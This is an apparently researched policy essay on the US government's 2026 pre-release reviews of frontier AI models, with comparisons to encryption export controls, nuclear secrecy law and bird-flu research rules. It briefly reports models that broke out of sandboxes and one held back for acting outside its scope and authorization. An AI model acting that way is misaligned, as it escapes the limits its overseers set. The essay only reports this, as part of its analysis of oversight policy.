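Ball did not expect a good standard soon. Nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI. Officials had hired a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee to run CAISI, then fired him within days. The rest of CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since the Mythos announcement. Ball thought that even a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

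Ball thinks the dangers are real and that the administration was right that something had to be done. He blames people in and around the White House who had spent the previous year dismissing the risks. He compares AI companies to the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to want clear rules after experiencing the Biden administration's use of raw power.

His prediction proved wrong within two weeks. Officials allowed Fable to return on July 1 and GPT-5.6 to be released on July 9, before they had finished their framework. But they did so without a published standard, so his complaint still holds. Officials who can approve a model without a standard can also reject one that way, and a developer can learn little from either decision about how they will treat its next model.

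### Consent or compulsion

There is a good case that OpenAI acted freely. No law required it to wait, and the 13-day delay was short compared with the FDA's six- or ten-month reviews. Developers often stagger releases when they are worried about a model. OpenAI presented the phased release partly as its own precaution, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model.

OpenAI had also accepted government testing long before anyone threatened a developer. Altman said the company was "happy" when it signed its agreement with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. But that agreement covered access, research and feedback, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to let officials influence the release date.

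OpenAI's explanation suggests that it felt some pressure. A company that is free to release a finished model gets the broadest availability by releasing it. Waiting is the "strongest path" only if the company expects that refusing would leave it worse off. OpenAI may have feared a letter like Anthropic's, or it may have worried about government contracts or losing its influence over the framework. The government could impose any of these consequences.

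The Fable directive made one such consequence, a shutdown, easy to imagine, and Fable was still offline when OpenAI announced its preview. CNA reported that day that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had confidentially filed to go public, so a shutdown would have come at a terrible time. OpenAI would have thought of the directive even if no official mentioned it.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, similarly writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) that the process's only basis was government pressure and labs "likely calculating that resisting costs more than complying". The word "likely" indicates that she was inferring the companies' motives rather than reporting what anyone at OpenAI had said.

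The most useful evidence would be what happened to a developer after it refused a request. Anthropic's refusal on June 12 is the only known case, but it is an imperfect one because officials were asking the company to withdraw a model already in use, and some of them already distrusted it. Records of the GPT-5.6 talks would also help. They would point to compulsion if they showed that officials raised export controls, or to ordinary negotiation if they showed that OpenAI rejected some of the changes officials wanted and still got its release.

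A company can also be both willing to wait and afraid to refuse. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of June and early July, because Anthropic kept its models up against the government's wishes and lost them within hours, and OpenAI then waited until officials were satisfied. But two cases in one month could equally have been an improvised response to a new kind of model, and the framework was supposed to replace that improvisation.

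### The August framework

The administration finished the framework by the order's August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS on August 3 but gave no details about its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework itself is not classified, unlike the tests and thresholds (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), so the administration chose to keep it secret.

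Officials told a handful of companies at an August 4 briefing that the framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

Reports conflict on who had seen the framework by then. Constantin says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported just before the briefing that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen any details. Perhaps the draft was an early one, or only a few employees saw it. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If it does, the GPT-5.6 review is probably the best public guide to its contents.

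Smaller companies knew less about the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the text. A company that officials haven't briefed may hesitate to volunteer for a process it can't read about. Politico's sources said the review would cover only the top models from American developers, which would exempt most such companies, but these companies have no document to check that against.

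By September 10 the White House had not published the framework or said when it might, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that it took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had written to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The White House does not appear to have published any of the framework by early December.

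Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of outside testing, which is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If nobody can see the criteria, people can suspect favoritism when a model passes and a grudge when it fails. The article accepts that some test details should stay secret, since attackers could use them, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

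Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives a reason to be less alarmed. It argues that there "isn't a ball to hide yet", because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the practical value of the review is that it warns the government early about what new models can do. The government could use that warning for its own cyber operations, so it would want to keep the results private anyway.

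The GPT-5.6 review did more than give the government warning, because OpenAI made changes during the talks and the public had to wait for the talks to end before getting the model. If the review had only given warning, it would have been a form of intelligence gathering, and the comparison with drug approval would mostly fail.

### Public thresholds and classified tests

De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with dangerous hacking abilities, and that some of its methods should stay secret. She proposes publishing the threshold for review and classifying only the tests. She takes the idea from export rules, where the government has long published which encryption and computer hardware are covered while keeping its assessment methods classified.

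Before developers finish training a model, they should be able to predict whether the government will review it. Computing power is attractive as a threshold because developers know in advance how much they will use, but De Mooy regards it as a rough screen. Developers can plan their training to stay under the threshold, and cheap retraining can later give a model new abilities. She would therefore combine it with tests of what the model can do, and update the criteria over time.

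She also wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer could release the model. To keep restricting it, officials would have to name a legal authority and state their reasons. Every review would end in one of five results: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. The developer would get a written explanation and could appeal to a different government authority. The government would publish its criteria for choosing partners, along with yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

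This is a little harder than the encryption comparison makes it sound. Anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but a developer can learn how well a model hacks only by testing it, and developers can't run a classified test. With De Mooy's public screen, developers wouldn't know how a review would turn out, but they would know to expect one, which is more than they know now.

Release by default would bring back, for AI, the automatic approval that Congress removed from drug law in 1962. The deadline would put pressure on officials, who might have few options once it passed because their power over hosted models is doubtful. Developers would be strongly protected against stalling, but a dangerous model could reach the public because its reviewers were slow.

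### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks those controls, and then an outside auditor does. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

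The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were also at the White House that day, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but neither company is among the six signatories.

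The auditor also has a narrower task than the FDA's government reviewers, who decide whether the product itself is safe enough. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes clauses under which the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A company with lax controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed.

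None of the quoted clauses gives officials access to a model before release, so the accord doesn't replace the August framework. Its tone is very different from that of June, when the same administration took a model offline. Hours before announcing the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The signatories did concede that turning the four layers into law might make sense as the technology develops.

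On December 3 administration officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. The companies have until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum standards for their controls, so some auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

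### Later releases

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Some cybersecurity customers got it first, with other paying customers to follow, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Altman said the company had submitted Astra for the government's review, and he called the process "productive". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception and similar behavior.

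OpenAI itself imposed the longest publicly known delay of the fall. In late September it held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited until November 17 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, several times longer than the government had made them wait for GPT-5.6.

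GPT-6.2 Astra had stronger hacking abilities than the previous version, yet OpenAI released it to ChatGPT Work subscribers, users of its coding tool and software developers on the same day. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes a normal product launch with no preview for selected partners.

Google was more cautious. On September 30 it announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, and released it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company was voluntarily giving the US government early access. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google would use the testers' feedback to strengthen the model's safeguards before a wider release, for which it set no date. In October Google also limited initial access to its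 next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* describes this as the company's own gradual approach.

On November 9, Anthropic released new versions of the two models at the center of the June dispute. It made Fable 5.2 available to all users and let organizations apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside groups that tested the underlying model before release: the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR. American officials probably saw the model before release too, since Anthropic had promised in July to give them earlier access to major new models.

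In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. In June, officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they did not publicly object to the change in November.

There is no public sign that the government has delayed a model since July. Companies have also held models back on their own, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI would have staggered GPT-5.6's release in some form without a request. The practice may now be close to what the order describes, in which developers share their models early and then release them when they choose.

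But a stricter system could produce the same record. Developers may now negotiate with officials before they announce a release date, in which case customers would never see a delay. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request because OpenAI announced the model while it was still waiting. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have said how long the government had Astra or Argon, or whether it asked for changes.

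## Encryption software: from export licenses to a one-time review

De Mooy took her idea of public thresholds and secret tests from the export rules on encryption, which are the closest American precedent for restricting frontier models. Encryption software, which both banks and armies need, scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s American companies sold it worldwide, and foreign programmers soon offered software that was just as strong. The government tried to restrict its spread with export controls, the same kind of law that Lutnick used against Fable.

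### From munition to ordinary product

Until the end of 1996, most encryption software was on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks and body armor, and a company needed a license from the State Department to export it. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a ruling on these controls, the Ninth Circuit appeals court quoted a senior State Department official who warned that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to deny the United States access to vital information.

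Licensing decisions depended largely on the length of the key. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second can test them all in about 18 minutes. At that speed, testing every 56-bit key would take about 2.3 years, and testing every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review, while stronger products usually needed a license. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to Americans, so some made a strong version for the US market and a weaker one for export.

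In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which already controlled other products with both civilian and military uses. He cited the growing use of encryption for legitimate privacy and the market's importance to the American economy (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

At first the move changed little. Commerce officials still decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, and the department's rules were stricter for encryption than for other software. The usual exceptions for published software and for software already available abroad didn't apply. The rules explicitly treated posting encryption source code online as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners out. In 2026 the department had no comparable provision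 on letting foreigners use a hosted model. The executive order (White House, 1996) allowed but did not require the commerce secretary to consider whether foreigners already sold comparable products.

The administration also offered to let companies export 56-bit products for up to two years if they promised to build in key recovery, a system in which someone keeps a spare key that officials can obtain. In *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that key recovery would create global surveillance without privacy safeguards. It also pointed out that American companies dominated the world market, so limits on their exports left international communications vulnerable.

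In January 2000, the government largely replaced licenses for each export sale of encryption with one technical review of the product. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) made this change in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which let companies export encryption of any strength to private buyers in almost every country and sell retail products to foreign governments too. In October 2000, another bureau rule with the same title removed a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Norway.

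### How a product gets out today

The current version of this system is License Exception ENC, in section 740.17 of the export regulations. A license exception is a standing permission to export without a license if the exporter meets certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out what a company must do before exporting, which depends on the product and the buyer.

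An American company can send encryption software to its own foreign subsidiary, or give it to its foreign employees for internal work, without notifying the government. The company classifies most ordinary products itself and lists them in a report due the following February. For more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code and products customized for governments, it must submit a classification request and, for many destinations, wait 30 days.

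Suppose an Ohio company makes a box that encrypts traffic between a firm's offices, using 256-bit keys and handling 1,000 megabits a second. Such equipment falls into the sensitive group if its keys are longer than 80 bits and it handles at least 250 megabits a second, so the company knows before building anything that it will have to file. On March 1 it submits a request online with a technical questionnaire. BIS reviews the request, as does an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is based.

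The company can ship to any buyer in Norway or Japan as soon as it has filed. Starting March 31, it can also ship to a bank in Brazil unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has told it otherwise. It still needs a license to sell to the Brazilian army, because BIS requires one for "more sensitive" government buyers outside the favored countries (*When a license is required*). The exception doesn't cover Iran or North Korea. The company must report its sales twice a year. It doesn't need a new review for a patch or a new product name, and it only has to report a longer key, but it must file again for a new encryption algorithm.

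If BIS says nothing for 30 days, the company can export, much as a drug company could start selling under the 1938 law if the FDA didn't object. But BIS can pause the 30-day count to get more information, or for any other reason it thinks necessary for an accurate classification. It can also ask questions after the 30 days, and suspend the company's use of the exception if the company doesn't answer.

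The exception covers some hacking tools. A company must file a classification request for encryption products that can attack or disrupt networks, but it can ship one to a bank in Paris as soon as it has filed. It can't use the exception if it knows the buyer will break into systems without the owner's permission, and separate rules on hacking software may also apply. By contrast, Lutnick's June letter required a license before the same bank could use Fable.

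### Three lawsuits over source code

When the export controls were strictest, three Americans sued over them. One of them, the engineer Phil Karn, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier containing the source code of several strong encryption programs. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, and the department said the disk was a munition. Karn's *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) criticizes officials for apparently deciding that "foreigners can't type" the code from the book.

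Karn lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the Munitions List. He was willing to assume that source code was protected speech, but he found that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do, not because of the ideas the code expressed, and that the government's interest in foreign intelligence justified the restriction. He refused to weigh Karn's argument that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, because he considered that a foreign policy judgment for the president.

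After encryption export controls moved to Commerce, the D.C. Circuit sent *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) back to the district court without ruling on the constitutional question. In February 1999 a new judge ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the book really differed for someone who wanted a working encryption program. The January 2000 rules then allowed the export of published source code, and Karn let the court dismiss his case as moot, saying he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes".

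Daniel Bernstein's case raised broader constitutional issues. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It was partly a political joke. The Munitions List covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short, fixed-length output, and Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could build encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told him that he needed a license to export the code, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. (It dropped its claim to the paper after he sued in 1995.)

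On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The Commerce rules therefore imposed a prior restraint, making scientists get permission before they could speak, and left the decision to officials' "boundless discretion". Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and rejected applicants couldn't go to court. Fletcher added that much software is not expressive at all.

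The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought this got the typical case backwards, because few people can read encryption code and most who want it intend to encrypt their messages. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the court agreed in September 1999. It withdrew the opinion, so Fletcher's ruling is not binding precedent, although people often cite it as if it were. The January 2000 rules came out before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he lost in 2003 for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003)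 recounts that a Justice Department lawyer had by then promised in court that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. For example, researchers at a conference wouldn't have to email officials every time they changed an algorithm.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs needed an export license. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a license if it contained controlled software. A trial judge held that the code was too functional to count as protected speech.

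The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They said that what the code does still matters when a court decides how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The court didn't decide whether the licensing rules met that standard or gave officials too much discretion. It left the trial judge to examine the amended rules first.

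Junger settled rather than risk the ruling he had won, according to his statement in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*. He also complained that the government kept getting such cases dismissed by promising not to enforce the law as written. Legion's lawsuit over Fable ended similarly, after Commerce had lifted the controls. The three suits over encryption produced one appellate ruling that still stands. It protects source code as speech but leaves open whether the government may require a license to publish it.

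### What the precedent supports

Opponents of AI licensing can find plenty of support in the export controls of the 1990s, which kept strong US encryption products from foreign customers. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into falling back on the weakened keys once made for export. The controls also failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Bernstein's lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) noted that it had been available in Europe for years before the US changed its rules.

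But a control can be useful even if some people get around it. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, even if something better is free to download. The controls were therefore valuable to the NSA because of the market dominance that CDT complained about. Richey made a related point, that lifting the restriction would give foreign intelligence services more encryption products to choose from. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much intelligence the delay preserved, so it is hard to judge whether the delay was justified.

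A government might also be able to delay foreign AI for longer than it delayed foreign encryption. Any good programmer with a copy of Schneier's book could type in a strong encryption program, but training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. It is unclear how much longer the delay would be, given Sacks's forecast that foreign models would be skilled at hacking within six months.

Supporters of review can point out that American companies have sold encryption since 2000 under public thresholds and a 30-day waiting period, and that encryption now protects nearly every phone and website. A review before export clearly doesn't have to cripple an industry. The review's survival is much weaker evidence that it protects anyone, because it lasted partly through government concessions. Most products skip the wait, the government's silence counts as approval, and the government no longer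 tries to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign buyers. Companies would fight much harder against a review that regularly stopped frontier models.

The case for control may be stronger for AI, because encryption mainly protects its user. When a bank in Brazil encrypts its records, the NSA may lose a source of intelligence, but no one's computer is damaged. A model that finds security flaws helps anyone who uses it, including a criminal attacking that bank. But withholding such a model also hurts defenders, as the Glasswing partners found when they lost access to Mythos 5, so this difference is only a limited argument for control.

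Thresholds are also easier to apply to encryption than to AI, since the Ohio company knows its product's key length and speed from the design. But the encryption rule describes some products in words rather than numbers. It covers tools "capable of attacking, denying, disrupting" networks, and a company has to judge for itself whether its product fits that description. A published rule for AI could describe some abilities the same way.

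The two technologies differ most in whether they can be withdrawn after release. No order could have recalled Schneier's book, but Anthropic shut off Fable within hours. Officials can wait to see how people use a hosted model and still act, which weakens the argument for holding up every release in advance. They can't do that with an open-weight model, which is much closer to Karn's floppy disk. In 2000 the government stopped trying to control published encryption code. If it made the same choice for AI, it would review hosted models but exempt open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off after release.

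## Nuclear designs and pathogen research: review before publication

The encryption controls limited where companies could sell a product. Governments have also tried to stop people from publishing their own work on two more dangerous subjects, how to build a nuclear weapon and how to make a virus spread more easily. Under American law, publishing a nuclear weapon design can be a crime no matter who produced it, while the rules on risky virus research depend mostly on who funded it.

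### Reactors and secrets

Senator Graham was referring to power plants when he compared AI to nuclear power in 2023. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars anyone from building or running a reactor without a federal license, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now issues. Licensing works much like drug approval. The commission publishes its requirements, a company has to show that its plant will be safe, and the company can challenge a refusal in court.

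The act defines "restricted data" as all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, about producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or about using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. People often call this data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, while most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

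The Atomic Energy Act's definition of restricted data applies regardless of who had the idea or where it came from. A physicist who has never seen a classified document could work out part of a bomb design at home, and under the act's wording the result would be restricted data. Anyone who publishes it with reason to believe it would help a foreign country can face up to ten years in prison. The government can also ask a court to block publication in advance, as it did in 1979.

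### The H-bomb article

That year *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Morland said he had taken all of it from unclassified sources, and the government replied that it contained restricted data. Both claims could be true, because a born-secret rule can restrict information even when it comes from unclassified sources.

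Officials offered to rewrite the article without the restricted parts, but the magazine refused, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. On March 9 Robert Warren, a federal judge from Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication, and on March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction. According to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, he reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

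This comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country build one sooner. So he was asking how much the article added to what such a country could already do. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the same question in the case of Fable.

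Other people soon showed how much anyone could find out. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter, Joe Manning, to public libraries in Wisconsin and Illinois, and after a week of research he wrote an article about thermonuclear weapons. *The Progressive*'s editor described this on Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that June, and said the court order barred him from even saying whether Manning was right.

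Warren refused to lift the injunction in June. The government abandoned the case after other newspapers printed the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted a little over six months. By dropping the case, the government avoided an appeal it might have lost. No appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret, so the rule remains in force and largely untested.

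The injunction failed to keep Morland's information secret. That doesn't show that the act fails in general, because successfully kept secrets don't appear in court records, and engineering details are harder to reconstruct than a basic principle. Anyone who learns the design also still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. Users of an open-weight AI model face a much lower barrier, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

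### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also withhold a patent and forbid the applicant to reveal the invention if officials believe that disclosure would harm national security. The order stays in force until they lift it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which collects the Patent Office's figures, reports that 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 125 in 2023 and 45 in 2020. The Navy and the Air Force account for most of the recent increase.

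Most orders apply to inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors, are more troubling for free speech. Agencies imposed 25 of them in 2023 and none in 2024, so they did not contribute to the recent jump. In an older post, the Federation of American Scientists called these orders a constitutional anomaly and said nobody had successfully challenged one in court.

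Officials don't publish the criteria for these orders, just as they keep the threshold for reviewing AI models secret. But an inventor can usually avoid an order by keeping the invention as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. AI developers already do this with many of their methods, and they don't need a patent to release a model.

### Two bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. The US government had funded both projects, according to *A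 bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, and the two teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that people could misuse, to read the drafts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments, though selected researchers would still get the full details. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they thought the benefits for vaccines and monitoring birds did not justify the risk of misuse.

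Fouchier argued that countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for so they could stamp out an outbreak quickly. He also thought terrorists had much easier options than altering H5N1, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days.

The plan to withhold details lasted about three months. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries, who wanted the journals to publish everything. The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers, and it cleared both on March 30. Its members had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. But *One Study, Two Paths* quotes one of them, Ken Berns, who gave the more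 practical reason that there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and that no agency wanted to run one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

A developer of a hosted AI model can solve Berns's problem. Anthropic could let selected organizations use Mythos without giving them the weights, and could cut off any that misused it. The board, by contrast, would have had to trust every scientist who received the missing pages not to pass them on.

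### An export license for a manuscript

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no law meant for that. Slides from a 2015 Dutch presentation, posted by the UN disarmament office UNODA (2021), describe an export license as "the only instrument available". European Union export rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses, but exempt fundamental research. Fouchier said the exemption applied to him. But the Dutch researcher Koos van der Bruggen points out in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier at other times described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

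CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (April 17, 2012) reported that Fouchier would submit the revised paper to *Science* without an export license, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison. He soon applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the license that month.

His employer, Erasmus, then went to court over whether the government could require a license. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, so similar H5N1 studies would also need a license, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. (The decision is dated June 22 in the Dutch slides and July 15 in Arms Control Law.) The judges held that Erasmus had no case because it had already received the license, and they did not decide whether the government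 could require one.

Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that, in the common opinion, researchers still needed a license, and that one who didn't want to apply could go to court only before applying. Suing first is unattractive because it would delay the paper, possibly for years. A researcher who publishes without a license risks prison, and one who gets a license can't challenge the requirement. Legion's suit over Fable ended without a ruling for a similar reason.

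The Dutch and American governments also both used export law to control more than exports. In theory, Fouchier needed no license to publish in a Dutch journal for Dutch readers, but copies would have reached other countries within days. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic likewise ended up cutting off access for Americans.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Biologists call research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities gain-of-function research. Under a 2017 policy that replaced the pause, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed certain experiments before the department funded them.

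Critics say that neither the pause nor the 2017 panel did much. Reason (2025) reports that during the pause the National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan, and that the panel never reviewed those experiments. NIH officials have disputed whether that work met the government's definition. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects and allowed almost all of them. It saw only what funding officials sent it, so its record can't show whether few projects were dangerous enough to need review.

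The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on May 6, 2025. Universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 5, the day before, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

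The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and this could seriously harm society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

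Suppose a university virologist wants NIH money to study how a bat virus attaches to human cells. The virologist must first state in writing whether the work could produce one of the seven outcomes, and the university must certify the answer. If the work could produce one, the university's review committee weighs the risks and benefits and drafts a plan for avoiding that outcome. A new national board then makes a recommendation to NIH, within 90 days where practicable. If the virus unexpectedly becomes more transmissible during the project, the virologist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

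After a violation, the virologist and the university can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. Five years without federal grants could force a university laboratory to close. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that false statements might also lead to fraud claims.

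As of late 2026 the ban is in force. The reviews also need the national board, which was due in mid-October, and NIH's detailed rules, which were due in mid-November, but it is unclear whether officials met either deadline. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects that NIH flagged in 2025 as possibly dangerous remain paused until both the board and the rules exist.

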